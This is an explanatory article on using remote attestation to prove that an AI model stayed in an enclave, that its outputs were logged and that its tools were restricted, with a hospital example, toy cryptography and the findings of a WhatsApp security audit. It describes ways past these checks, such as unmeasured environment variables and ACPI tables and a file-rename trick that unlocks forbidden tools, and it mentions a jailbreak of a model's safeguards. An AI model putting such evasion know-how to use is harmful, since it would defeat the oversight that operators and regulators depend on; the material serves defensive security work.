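# Remote attestation of AI deployment conditions: proving that a model stayed in an enclave, outputs were logged and tools were restricted

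## Conditions on access to AI models, and the problem of proving they were kept

Remote attestation lets a computer produce signed, hardware-backed evidence of the software it is running. It matters for AI because developers and governments increasingly let some people use the strongest models on conditions about how they use them. Previously, a developer would keep a model private, sell access to anyone with an account, or publish it outright. Whoever sets the conditions needs to know whether users kept them, which is hard to check when someone else controls the machine.

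In this setting, a credential is permission issued to a named deployer or user to run or use a model under stated conditions. Security engineers also use the word for passwords, login tokens and secret keys, but someone can have either without the other. In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access without permission to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected users. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Conversely, an organisation approved under Daybreak, OpenAI's approval scheme for cybersecurity work, gets nothing new from it until an administrator switches the feature on.

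A deployment condition is a requirement attached to a credential about how the holder runs the model, such as where it runs, what is logged and which tools it can use. It differs from an eligibility test, such as confirming that an applicant is a hospital, which the provider can do once before issuing the credential. If the condition is that the hospital logs what the model produces, compliance is in question again with every output.

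### A hospital with three conditions

Take a hospital group that wants a restricted model to read patient records and advise its doctors. It will not send the records to an outside company, so it asks to run the model on its own servers. The developer agrees, on three conditions:

- The weights stay in an enclave. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model for good. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change.
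- The hospital logs every output, so that an investigator can later find misuse or a dangerous error.
- The model can call only two tools, meaning outside programs that it can set to work. One searches the group's patient records and the other checks for drug interactions. The model cannot send e-mail, browse the web or write a prescription.

Companies already sell something close to this. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product that runs Gemini models on a customer's own hardware, inside confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that each contain a whole virtual machine. The customer must first order and install Google-certified equipment.

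In September 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme similar to the logging condition. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how banks and other customers can keep the records of their model use in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan those records for signs of misuse. Anthropic wants records kept over time because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and checking each exchange alone would miss it. Anthropic and its cloud partners still serve the model, so the traffic passes through machines that the customer does not run. The hospital, by contrast, both runs the model and keeps the logs, so if it fails to record an output, nobody else has seen that output.

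### Who could cheat, and why

The provider is the organisation that developed the model and controls its weights. The operator is the hospital group, which runs the model on its hardware and whose compliance is in question. A relying party is anyone who acts on the evidence, in this case a health regulator, the hospital's insurer, the provider or a patient. The verifier is the party or service that checks the evidence and reports the result to the relying party.

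The operator is the most obvious party to break the conditions, mostly for mundane reasons. Ordinary servers may be cheaper than ones with enclaves. A log entry that shows the model recommending a fatal dose would help the other side in a lawsuit, so the operator may want to remove it. Doctors may ask for a third tool, and an administrator may add it to help them without thinking of the credential. An employee could also copy the weights and sell them, against the wishes of the hospital's management.

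The other parties have reasons to cheat too. A provider could ship a newer or cheaper model than the one the regulator approved, or build in a hidden channel that sends patient data back to its own servers. A verifier that depends on fees from operators loses business each time it fails one. After an accident, an insurer would save money by declaring the evidence defective, and a regulator could use logs obtained for safety purposes to investigate something unrelated. Each party should therefore be able to check the evidence itself, rather than rely on another party to vouch for it.

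One organisation can also hold several of these roles. A company that serves its own model from servers it controls or rents is both provider and operator, and a regulator checking whether it kept a condition must rely mostly on what the company says. The United States government and Anthropic were in roughly this position in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of this. Anthropic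 later found in tests that much weaker models could do the same tasks.

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a government licence before any foreign national could have access and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to the Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By midnight Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

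The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence. The essay argues that answering a prompt probably does not count as exporting anything, since the user never receives the weights or the source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

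Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Mythos 5 to be released to a list of named organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that all of them were American and that cyber defenders in allied countries stayed cut off. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened it to users globally on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

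Anthropic said the ban on foreigners shut out Americans as well because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that users sign up with an e-mail address and a form that does not ask for nationality, that a commercial VPN (a service that disguises where a connection comes from) defeats location checks, and that an American could forward the model's answers to someone else. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many people reach a model without logging in to it, through a company's internal tools or through automated agents that send it requests. Even a passport check would have misclassified lawful US residents with foreign passports, because the regulations that the Harvard essay cites do not count them as foreign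 nationals.

R Street concludes that compliance was "completely impossible". That seems right for a Friday evening but too strong for a longer period. Companies do check identities online. Anthropic itself revised its privacy policy so that it could ask consumers for government identification from 8 July, though Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the change excluded business subscriptions, which is where the indirect users are. A less charitable explanation, which Reddie (2026) mentions in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that a total shutdown may have served a political purpose, and both explanations could be true.

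The government got around the problem by changing the condition. Lutnick's second letter exempted the listed organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Nobody then had to establish the nationality of individuals at those organisations, because Anthropic could simply look up which organisation an account belonged to.

Lutnick justified the change by writing that he had determined "appropriate safeguards are in place", but neither his letter nor the public statements around it let an outsider check this. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter at length and found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. On 30 June, in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the reporters still could not tell what had changed, particularly about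 access by foreign nationals. Anthropic did describe a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, thought them extraordinarily strong. But that centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, and its verdict is public only in Anthropic's summary. The tests also concerned resistance to misuse, so they could not show who was using the model.

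Remote attestation alone would not have solved the nationality problem, because it gives evidence about software and machines, which do not reveal who is using them. At most, it could have shown that a program that turned away unverified users was running. The conditions in the hospital example are better suited to attestation because all three concern what a machine does.

### Tiered access and verified users

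Sorting users into tiers is older than the dispute. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages and shared it with selected partners first. By late 2026 it was routine. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 generally and Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes logging a condition of deployment for its strongest models. The company keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some business customers. OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Approved users get fewer refusals on security questions, and the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

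Daybreak's terms also show that a provider can enforce some conditions more easily than others. Each approval covers a particular organisation, workspace and project, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved network addresses. OpenAI can check these conditions on its own servers. It also forbids customers to share their access with third parties or test systems without authorisation, but for these rules it relies mostly on customers' honesty, along with whatever its monitoring detects.

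*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes tying permission to individual answers. Some questions are harmless or dangerous depending on who asks, such as which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and the text alone doesn't show which. In Wybitul's scheme, a classifier sorts each output by topic and risk, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. Basic biology stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries. For comparison, an existing safety filter wrongly refuses around 0.5%.

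The proposal is untested, and Wybitul acknowledges that it links real names to sensitive questions and could shut out researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a similar idea, with two versions of one model, one with a dangerous capability and one without. Users who pass a review reach the version with the capability through a separate, secured connection. The paper also raises the option of making that version widely available and checking permission only when someone tries to use the dangerous capability.

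All of these schemes require the provider, or someone it trusts, to sit between the model and the user. There is no such party when the model runs on the hospital's servers. The hospital's administrators would control the machines running the classifier, the permission check and the log, and could switch any of them off.

### Inspect, punish, or ask for evidence

A regulator can send inspectors, as export-control officials do for physical goods. According to R Street, these officials track serial numbers, assess the security of storage sites and visit to confirm that an item is where it should be and is being used as intended. An inspector could also visit the hospital, read its settings and sample its logs, but would learn mainly how things stood on that day.

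A regulator can also punish breaches. Lutnick's first letter relied on the threat of punishment, as do most contracts. The threat works to the extent that operators expect a breach to be discovered, and a copy of model weights on an unrecorded server may never be discovered.

The remaining option is to require evidence while the system runs. The hospital's servers would report what software they had loaded, at start-up and at intervals afterwards, and the provider would withhold the key that decrypts the weights from any server whose report was wrong. This option can be combined with inspections or fines, but it relies more on the technology because the party under suspicion controls the machine that produces the evidence. Two cryptographic tools make it possible to take such evidence seriously.

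A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from a word to a file of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different input with the same hash. So a regulator who has approved a settings file listing the hospital's two tools only needs to keep the file's 64-character hash. If someone adds a third tool, the file's hash will no longer match the one the regulator kept, and the regulator will know that the file has changed, but not how.

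A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret number. The signer keeps a private key and gives everyone a matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If someone has altered the message so that its hash is 5, the check fails. A forger needs the private key, and with numbers this small can work it out by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to factor them.

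A valid signature shows who signed a message and that the message has not changed since, but not that the message is true. The hospital could sign the sentence "we logged every output" on a day when it logged nothing, and the signature would still pass a regulator's check. Remote attestation tries to solve this problem by having the processor produce the statement instead of the hospital. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the hospital is not supposed to be able to reach.

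## How remote attestation works

To rely on the processor's signed statement, a verifier needs to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and which hashes the approved software should produce. Chip makers meet these needs in different ways. SEV-SNP, AMD's design for server processors, is a convenient example because AMD publishes its specifications.

### A key that the operator cannot reach

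During manufacture, AMD burns secret values into fuses in each processor, and no software can read them. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a small separate processor on the same chip starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware, the low-level software that operates a device. This secure processor derives a signing key from the fused secrets and the version numbers of the installed firmware, so the key differs between chips and changes with each firmware update. The derivation uses a one-way function, so someone who learns the key for an old, faulty version cannot work out the key for the repaired one. The hospital's administrators control everything that runs on the main cores, but they cannot use those cores to read the secure processor's memory.

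Anyone can generate a key pair, so the verifier also needs proof that this one belongs to an AMD chip. AMD provides this proof through certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key that covers one family of processors. The intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip at its current firmware version. A verifier that has AMD's root public key can check each certificate. It should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded copy with a fake.

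AMD offers another type of signing key, which leaves out the chip's identity, for cloud companies that don't want customers to learn which physical chip they are using. Leaving it out would be a drawback in the hospital's case, since the provider may want to tie the credential to particular machines. With either type of key, anyone who extracts the underlying secret can forge reports, as researchers have shown on one older generation of AMD chips.

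### Measuring software as it loads

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware loads a small program called a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing control to it, because a program that was already running could report a false hash of itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues add in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that the bootloader must not be able to alter the earlier stage's record of it.

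The hardware keeps the result, called a measurement, in a register that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it, by this rule:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars join one string to the end of another. In a toy version with two-digit numbers, the rule is to multiply the old value by 3, add the component's hash and keep the last two digits. Suppose the hospital's server loads its firmware, then its kernel, then the settings file that lists the two permitted tools.

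| Component loaded | Approved server | Server with a third tool |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware, hash 12 | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 |
| Kernel, hash 45 | 12 × 3 + 45 = 81 | 12 × 3 + 45 = 81 |
| Settings file, hash 30 (52 after the edit) | 81 × 3 + 30 = 273, so 73 | 81 × 3 + 52 = 295, so 95 |

The verifier receives 95 instead of the expected 73, which shows that something has changed. The order of loading also affects the result. If the server loads the same three approved files but with the settings before the kernel, the register goes from 12 to 66 to 43.

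An early change also alters the final value. A tampered kernel with hash 88 would leave the register at 24, and the approved settings file would then change it to 02 instead of 73. In the toy version, an attacker could hide the tampering by writing a settings file with hash 01, which would bring the register back to 73. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a file.

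The final value does not show which component changed, so machines often also keep an event log that lists the hash of each component in order. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, checks that the result matches the signed value, and can then look for the unfamiliar entry.

SEV-SNP applies the same idea to the starting memory of a virtual machine. For each page of memory, the secure processor hashes together the previous result, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. Asad and colleagues explain that, in a typical set-up, the final 384-bit value covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, the first files the kernel needs, the kernel's start-up options and the initial state of the processor.

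That value does not cover files that the machine later reads from disk or code that it downloads. These would normally include the hospital's settings file and the model weights. To cover them, the designer of the approved software has to continue the chain. For example, the kernel can measure a single hash that represents the whole disk, and Linux's dm-verity feature then checks each block against that hash as the machine reads it.

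### The signed report and how to check it

An attestation report is a statement of measurements signed with a key that traces back to the hardware maker. AMD's report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the chip's identity, the firmware versions, a set of policy flags, and 64 bytes that software inside the virtual machine can set to any value. One flag records whether the machine allows debugging, which must be disabled in real use because debugging tools can inspect the machine's memory.

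The 64 free bytes protect against replays. Without them, the hospital could start the approved software on Monday, save the report, restart with different software and send Monday's report on Tuesday. The verifier prevents this by sending a nonce, a fresh random number, which the software puts in the free bytes before the chip signs the report. The verifier can then reject a saved report because it has the wrong nonce.

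Birkholz and colleagues describe two other ways to show that a report is fresh. The machine can include a signed timestamp, but many enclaves have no trusted clock. Alternatively, a central service can periodically send everyone a new identifier, so the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each machine. A nonce shows only that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number, not when the chip took the measurements. If the hospital's server has been running for three months, a report requested today still contains the measurement from launch.

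The free bytes also help the verifier detect relayed reports. The hospital could pass the verifier's nonce to an honest server and return that server's report, while the verifier's network connection ended at a different machine. To rule this out, software in the enclave generates a key pair for the connection and puts a hash of the public key in the free bytes. The verifier then knows that only the attested machine can decrypt the verifier's messages.

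With the report in hand, the verifier:

- checks the certificates up to the maker's root key, and checks that the maker has not revoked any of them
- checks the signature on the report
- confirms that the free bytes contain the right nonce and key hash
- rejects firmware older than a minimum version, because old versions may have known flaws
- checks the policy flags, and compares the measurement with the reference value, which is the measurement that the approved configuration should produce.

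A verifier that checked only the signature would accept any program running on genuine AMD hardware, including a version of the hospital's software with logging removed.

Someone has to calculate the reference value in advance, which free tools can do from the firmware, the kernel, the initial RAM disk, the start-up options and the number of virtual processors. The result matches only if everyone builds the software into exactly the same bytes, so a compiler that embeds the time of day in a program will break the match. Every legitimate update also needs a new reference value.

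AMD reduces that work by letting the software's owner sign the expected measurement beforehand and supply it at launch. The secure processor then starts the software only if its measurement matches. The report includes a hash of the owner's key, so a verifier can keep a short list of approved signers instead of a long list of approved measurements. If the provider held the signing key, the hospital could still launch the software without the signed measurement, but the report would then lack the hash of the provider's key.

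### Roles, messages and the token format

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set out common terms for remote attestation in RFC 9334, an architecture document by Birkholz and colleagues. The document is informational and doesn't prescribe a protocol. In one of its example uses, which is close to the hospital's, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the customer's device has passed attestation.

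| Role in RFC 9334 | In the hospital example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The hospital's server | Evidence, such as the attestation report |
| Endorser | The chip maker | Endorsements, such as certificates for the chip's key |
| Reference value provider | Whoever built the approved software | Reference values |
| Verifier | An attestation service | Attestation results |
| Relying party | The model's provider, a regulator or an insurer | A decision, such as releasing the key |

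The verifier and the relying party each apply a policy set by its owner. The verifier's policy might require a minimum firmware version. The relying party's policy determines what to do with the verifier's result, and two relying parties can reasonably treat the same result differently.

The architecture describes two message routes. In the passport arrangement, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check arrangement, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer.

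The background check suits the provider's decision to release a key, because the result is current and the provider can choose the verifier. But the provider has to reach the verifier each time, and may see technical details of the hospital's machines that would help an attacker. The passport suits an insurer that wants occasional proof and isn't interested in the technical details. The hospital could show a result it obtained before changing its software, so the insurer should insist on a short expiry time. A relying party that has run a background check can also give the result back to the server to use as a passport elsewhere.

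In both arrangements the relying party trusts the verifier. RFC 9334 allows the relying party to request an attestation report from the verifier too, which would reveal a tampered verification program. The report would offer less protection against a verifier that adopts lenient policies to please paying operators. A regulator worried about lenient policies can run its own verifier, since the architecture lets one organisation hold several roles.

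*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (RFC 9711), by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, was published in April 2025 and defines a common format for these messages. A message is a signed list of claims, each with a name and a value, in either readable text (JSON) or a compact binary form (CBOR). The document's simplest example contains a nonce, a device serial number, a manufacturer number, a software name and a software version. The standard requires at least 64 bits of randomness in a nonce.

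Other claims report the measurements themselves, or the outcome of comparing them with reference values. The possible outcomes are success, failure, comparison not run and measurement absent. The last two prevent a skipped check from being mistaken for a successful one. For machines with several parts, the format has submodules, each with its own claims. Lundblade and colleagues warn that claims about one submodule don't apply to another, so a claim that debugging is off in the main processor doesn't imply that it is off in the GPU.

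The standard makes no claim mandatory, so a valid token can omit the fact that a regulator needs. Whoever sets a deployment condition should also specify which claims must be present, in what the standard calls a profile.

### Small enclaves and whole virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program and treat the operating system as untrusted. This keeps the trusted computing base small, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the evidence to be reliable. An auditor might realistically read all the code in such an enclave. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes SCONE, a platform built on SGX and Intel's newer technology that lets a relying party decide separately whether to trust each small service in an application.

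Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software runs with little change, but the trusted computing base now includes a complete kernel, so any kernel flaw is inside the protected area. Both exclude the hypervisor from that base. The hypervisor is the program that creates and schedules virtual machines, and it can normally read all their memory. The hospital's administrators run the hypervisor. Under SEV-SNP, they can still stop the virtual machine, deny it resources or observe the timing of its work, but they cannot read its memory or alter it undetected.

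Asad and colleagues find that the two confidential virtual machine designs differ mostly in naming and in the firmware interface. One difference is that AMD's secure processor signs the report directly, while TDX passes the measurements to a separate quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave that returns the signed report.

The hospital has little choice between large and small enclaves, because a large model needs graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work only with a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

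### Joining the GPU's evidence to the processor's

The GPU has its own fused identity key and produces its own report. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from patents, forum posts, the open part of the driver and experiments on an H100. Some of its account of the closed components is conjecture.

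Gu and colleagues report that the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a key for signing reports, and that a chain of five certificates connects this key to NVIDIA. Each report has 64 measurement records of firmware, settings and other components. A verifier inside the virtual machine checks the certificates, queries NVIDIA to see whether it has revoked any, and compares the records with reference files that NVIDIA publishes. The GPU becomes available for work only after these checks. The components they list don't include the model weights, so any evidence about which model is running has to come from the CPU side.

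The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine also agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they send each other. The hospital could tap the connection this data crosses, and the hypervisor can read the shared memory it passes through, but both would get only encrypted data.

A GPU report by itself shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not what software is sending it work. The processor's measurement identifies that software, and can also show that the virtual machine loaded an approved version of the program that checks the GPU. *C8s* (2026) therefore proposes an architecture for clusters of confidential machines in which the processor is the trust anchor and the GPU's evidence goes into one combined report. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device, and gives the example of a router in which one component collects evidence from the others and passes it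 on.

Intel (2026) offers this as a service. Its client software collects evidence from the confidential virtual machine and from up to eight GPUs, and sends it to Intel. Intel checks the virtual machine's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a signed token. Intel includes that token's contents in its own token, which has separate claims for each GPU and a single true-or-false result for all of them. In Intel's published sample, every GPU's claims include the same nonce, so a relying party can see that the reports were produced for the same request.

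This makes the hospital dependent on NVIDIA's service. If the service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and during a long delay the nonce may expire. Intel also offers a local program for checking GPU evidence, but the program still gets the reference values and the revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key and decides which measurements are correct, and an outside verifier has no independent source for any of these.

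*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, but its successors encrypt both. An H100 and a newer Blackwell GPU can each pass attestation, so a careful policy should name the GPU models it accepts.

### What it costs to run

NVIDIA tested confidential mode on its B300 GPUs with Intel TDX and Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Turning it on reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The loss was largest with short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests, and never exceeded 3.6% with long prompts.

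A company with an interest in selling GPUs chose that configuration, but a second benchmark gave broadly consistent results. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off. They found a performance loss of about 1–3% in a well-configured system. They work for Confidential.ai, another vendor in this field, but they also report losses of 30–40% with unmodified software or unfavourable workloads, and 10–13% when training a model.

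Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU. Each command takes at least 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, it took only 1.04 times as long. A hospital with good engineers would hardly notice the slowdown, but one that runs standard software in confidential mode might lose a third of its capacity and be tempted to turn the mode off.

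Neither benchmark includes the time needed for attestation. NVIDIA describes it as "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to individual requests. The usual evidence therefore dates from when the server started. The provider can request new reports while the server is running, and on AMD hardware these would show the current firmware version and active security fixes alongside the original launch measurement.

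### Tying an output to the machine

A start-up report contains nothing about any particular answer. If a patient is harmed and the hospital produces a log entry with a harmless recommendation, the report cannot show whether the model wrote it. Output binding deals with this by putting a hash of the input and output into the signed report, for instance:

free bytes = H(nonce || H(input) || H(output))

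Suppose the model recommended 50 milligrams of a drug and the hospital later changes the log to 5. An investigator who has the report can recompute the hash from the altered log and see that it doesn't match the signed value. The hospital cannot get a matching signature without the chip's key. However, the software in the enclave determines what is hashed, so the report is reliable evidence of the log only if the measured code hashes the right data.

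Requesting a hardware signature for every answer would be slow because AMD designed its secure processor for occasional security tasks, not steady traffic. A faster method builds on the connection key described earlier. At start-up, the enclave creates a signing key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its report. It then signs each input and output with the private key, and anyone can trace the signature back to the attested machine.

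Sokolov (2026) tested output binding on a small scale in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The test started with a signed record of what an AI agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The operator's own software writes such a record, so it can be correctly signed and still false. To address this, Sokolov tied the record to a report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds measurement registers and signs their values.

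The experiment simulated a measured boot that filled four registers, one of which represented the model. Sokolov then combined a hash of the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce and had the TPM sign the combination along with the registers. This tied the signature to the outcome but not to the input. A simple verifier checked the signature, the nonce and the register values in four cases.

| Case | What Sokolov did | Verdict |
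|---|---|---|
| Good state | Used the expected measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| Swapped model measurement | Put a different value in the model's register | Contested: the signature was valid but the register did not match |
| Replayed report | Sent the first report in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | Attached a different outcome to the first report | Rejected |

The swapped model is the most useful case because the record of the action still looked properly authorised, and only the register value showed the change. Separate verdicts for expired and contested reports would also help a regulator, since an expired report may just mean a slow network, while a contested one needs an explanation from the operator.

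The main limitation is that Sokolov emulated the TPM in software on a single workstation. Whoever controls a computer running an emulator can also get the signing key and use it to sign any register values. The hardware exists to keep that key from the operator, so the experiment tests the protocol's logic but not its security. The verifier also skipped checking the certificate chain, which would have exposed an emulator. The model's register held a made-up value because Sokolov never hashed an actual model, and the action record was also artificial. Sokolov acknowledges all of this and does not claim a new mechanism. SGX reports have long had a field for such bindings.

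Even on real hardware, an investigator could not usually confirm a bound output by running the model again. Text generation normally involves some randomness, so the same question can produce a different answer. Repeating the answer exactly would require the original settings and the random number generator's starting state. It would also require identical numerical software, because GPUs add numbers in varying order and the rounding errors differ. Without these, the binding links a particular answer to a particular measured state, and the investigator has to rely on the measured software to establish that the model produced the answer.

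## What a valid attestation report does and does not show

Suppose the hospital's server returns a report that passes all of the verifier's checks. The provider wants to conclude that the hospital kept a condition of its credential, for instance that the model could call only two tools. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and nobody has extracted it.
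2. The measurement covers everything that affects how the system behaves.
3. The measured code enforces the condition.
4. Nothing relevant changed on the machine after launch.
5. The report is fresh.
6. No relevant activity happened elsewhere, such as on a second server without an enclave.

All six premises have to hold, and the verifier's checks help with only two. The certificates support the claim about the key, unless someone has extracted the key, and the nonce shows the report is fresh. A report about one server cannot rule out activity on another. Coverage, the meaning of the code and changes after launch depend on how people designed and reviewed the software. A report can therefore pass every check while one of those premises is false.

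### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

Software can change its behaviour depending on what it reads as it runs, such as settings, hardware descriptions and model files. The most detailed public evidence of how this goes wrong comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing service, which uses a language model to summarise users' messages inside enclaves so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read them. It runs on AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs, much as the hospital's service would.

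Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the design. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025 and treated Meta's engineers as possible attackers, just as a provider would have to treat the hospital's administrators. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

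One of the eight concerned a disk of settings files that the host machine gave each virtual machine at start-up. The measurement did not cover this disk. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. An engineer could add the variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load extra code into a program, and point it at a malicious file on the same disk. That file would run with full administrator rights and could copy users' messages out through the logs. The measurement would not change, so the WhatsApp app would accept the report.

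Meta fixed this without measuring the disk. The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, so it can't include the slash that a file path needs.

The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplied. These tables describe the hardware to the operating system and can include small programs. Hess and colleagues wrote a table that declared a fake device, and when the virtual machine started, the device wrote a marker value to a memory address they chose. An attacker could read or change protected memory the same way. This time Meta extended the measurement. A new bootloader compares the tables with an expected hash, and the launch measurement includes that hash.

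The virtual machines that ran the language model also did not check the GPU's own report, so a valid processor measurement gave no assurance about the GPU, which did most of the computation. The virtual machines now check that report before the main service starts.

Model files were also a risk because Meta stored weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Meta switched to software that does not load such files. It did not fix another weakness, which was that its hashes of folders of weights and prompts left out the filenames. Meta hashed the contents of each file, sorted the hashes alphabetically by filename and hashed the result.

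The hospital could exploit the same weakness. Suppose its settings folder has a file called "allowed", which lists the two permitted tools, and a file called "blocked", which lists e-mail and web browsing. An administrator renames the first file "aaa" and the second "allowed". The contents and their order stay the same, so the hash does too, but the software now permits e-mail and web browsing. Meta argued that its private files cannot introduce unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder, but the hospital's administrator only has to rename two files and doesn't need to introduce any code.

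Some failures were in how the app checked reports, not in what the reports covered. The app sent no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could keep replaying its report with the stolen connection keys. It also accepted the firmware's self-reported version instead of checking AMD's certificate. Meta fixed both flaws. Overall, it resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four and left eight low-severity or informational ones unresolved. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could obtain users' messages during processing or kept them afterwards.

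Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that an enclave must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. The firm expects other deployments to repeat the flaws it found in WhatsApp's. It sells this kind of review and so has an interest in saying this, but Meta has far more security engineers than a hospital group does, and its design could still be breached in several ways while producing a valid report.

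The rule also makes the coverage premise more realistic. The measurement cannot cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, because patient records and doctors' questions affect it and nobody can measure them in advance. A record could even contain instructions to misuse a tool. The provider instead needs to know that nothing outside the measurement can break the condition.

### From a hash to the meaning of the code

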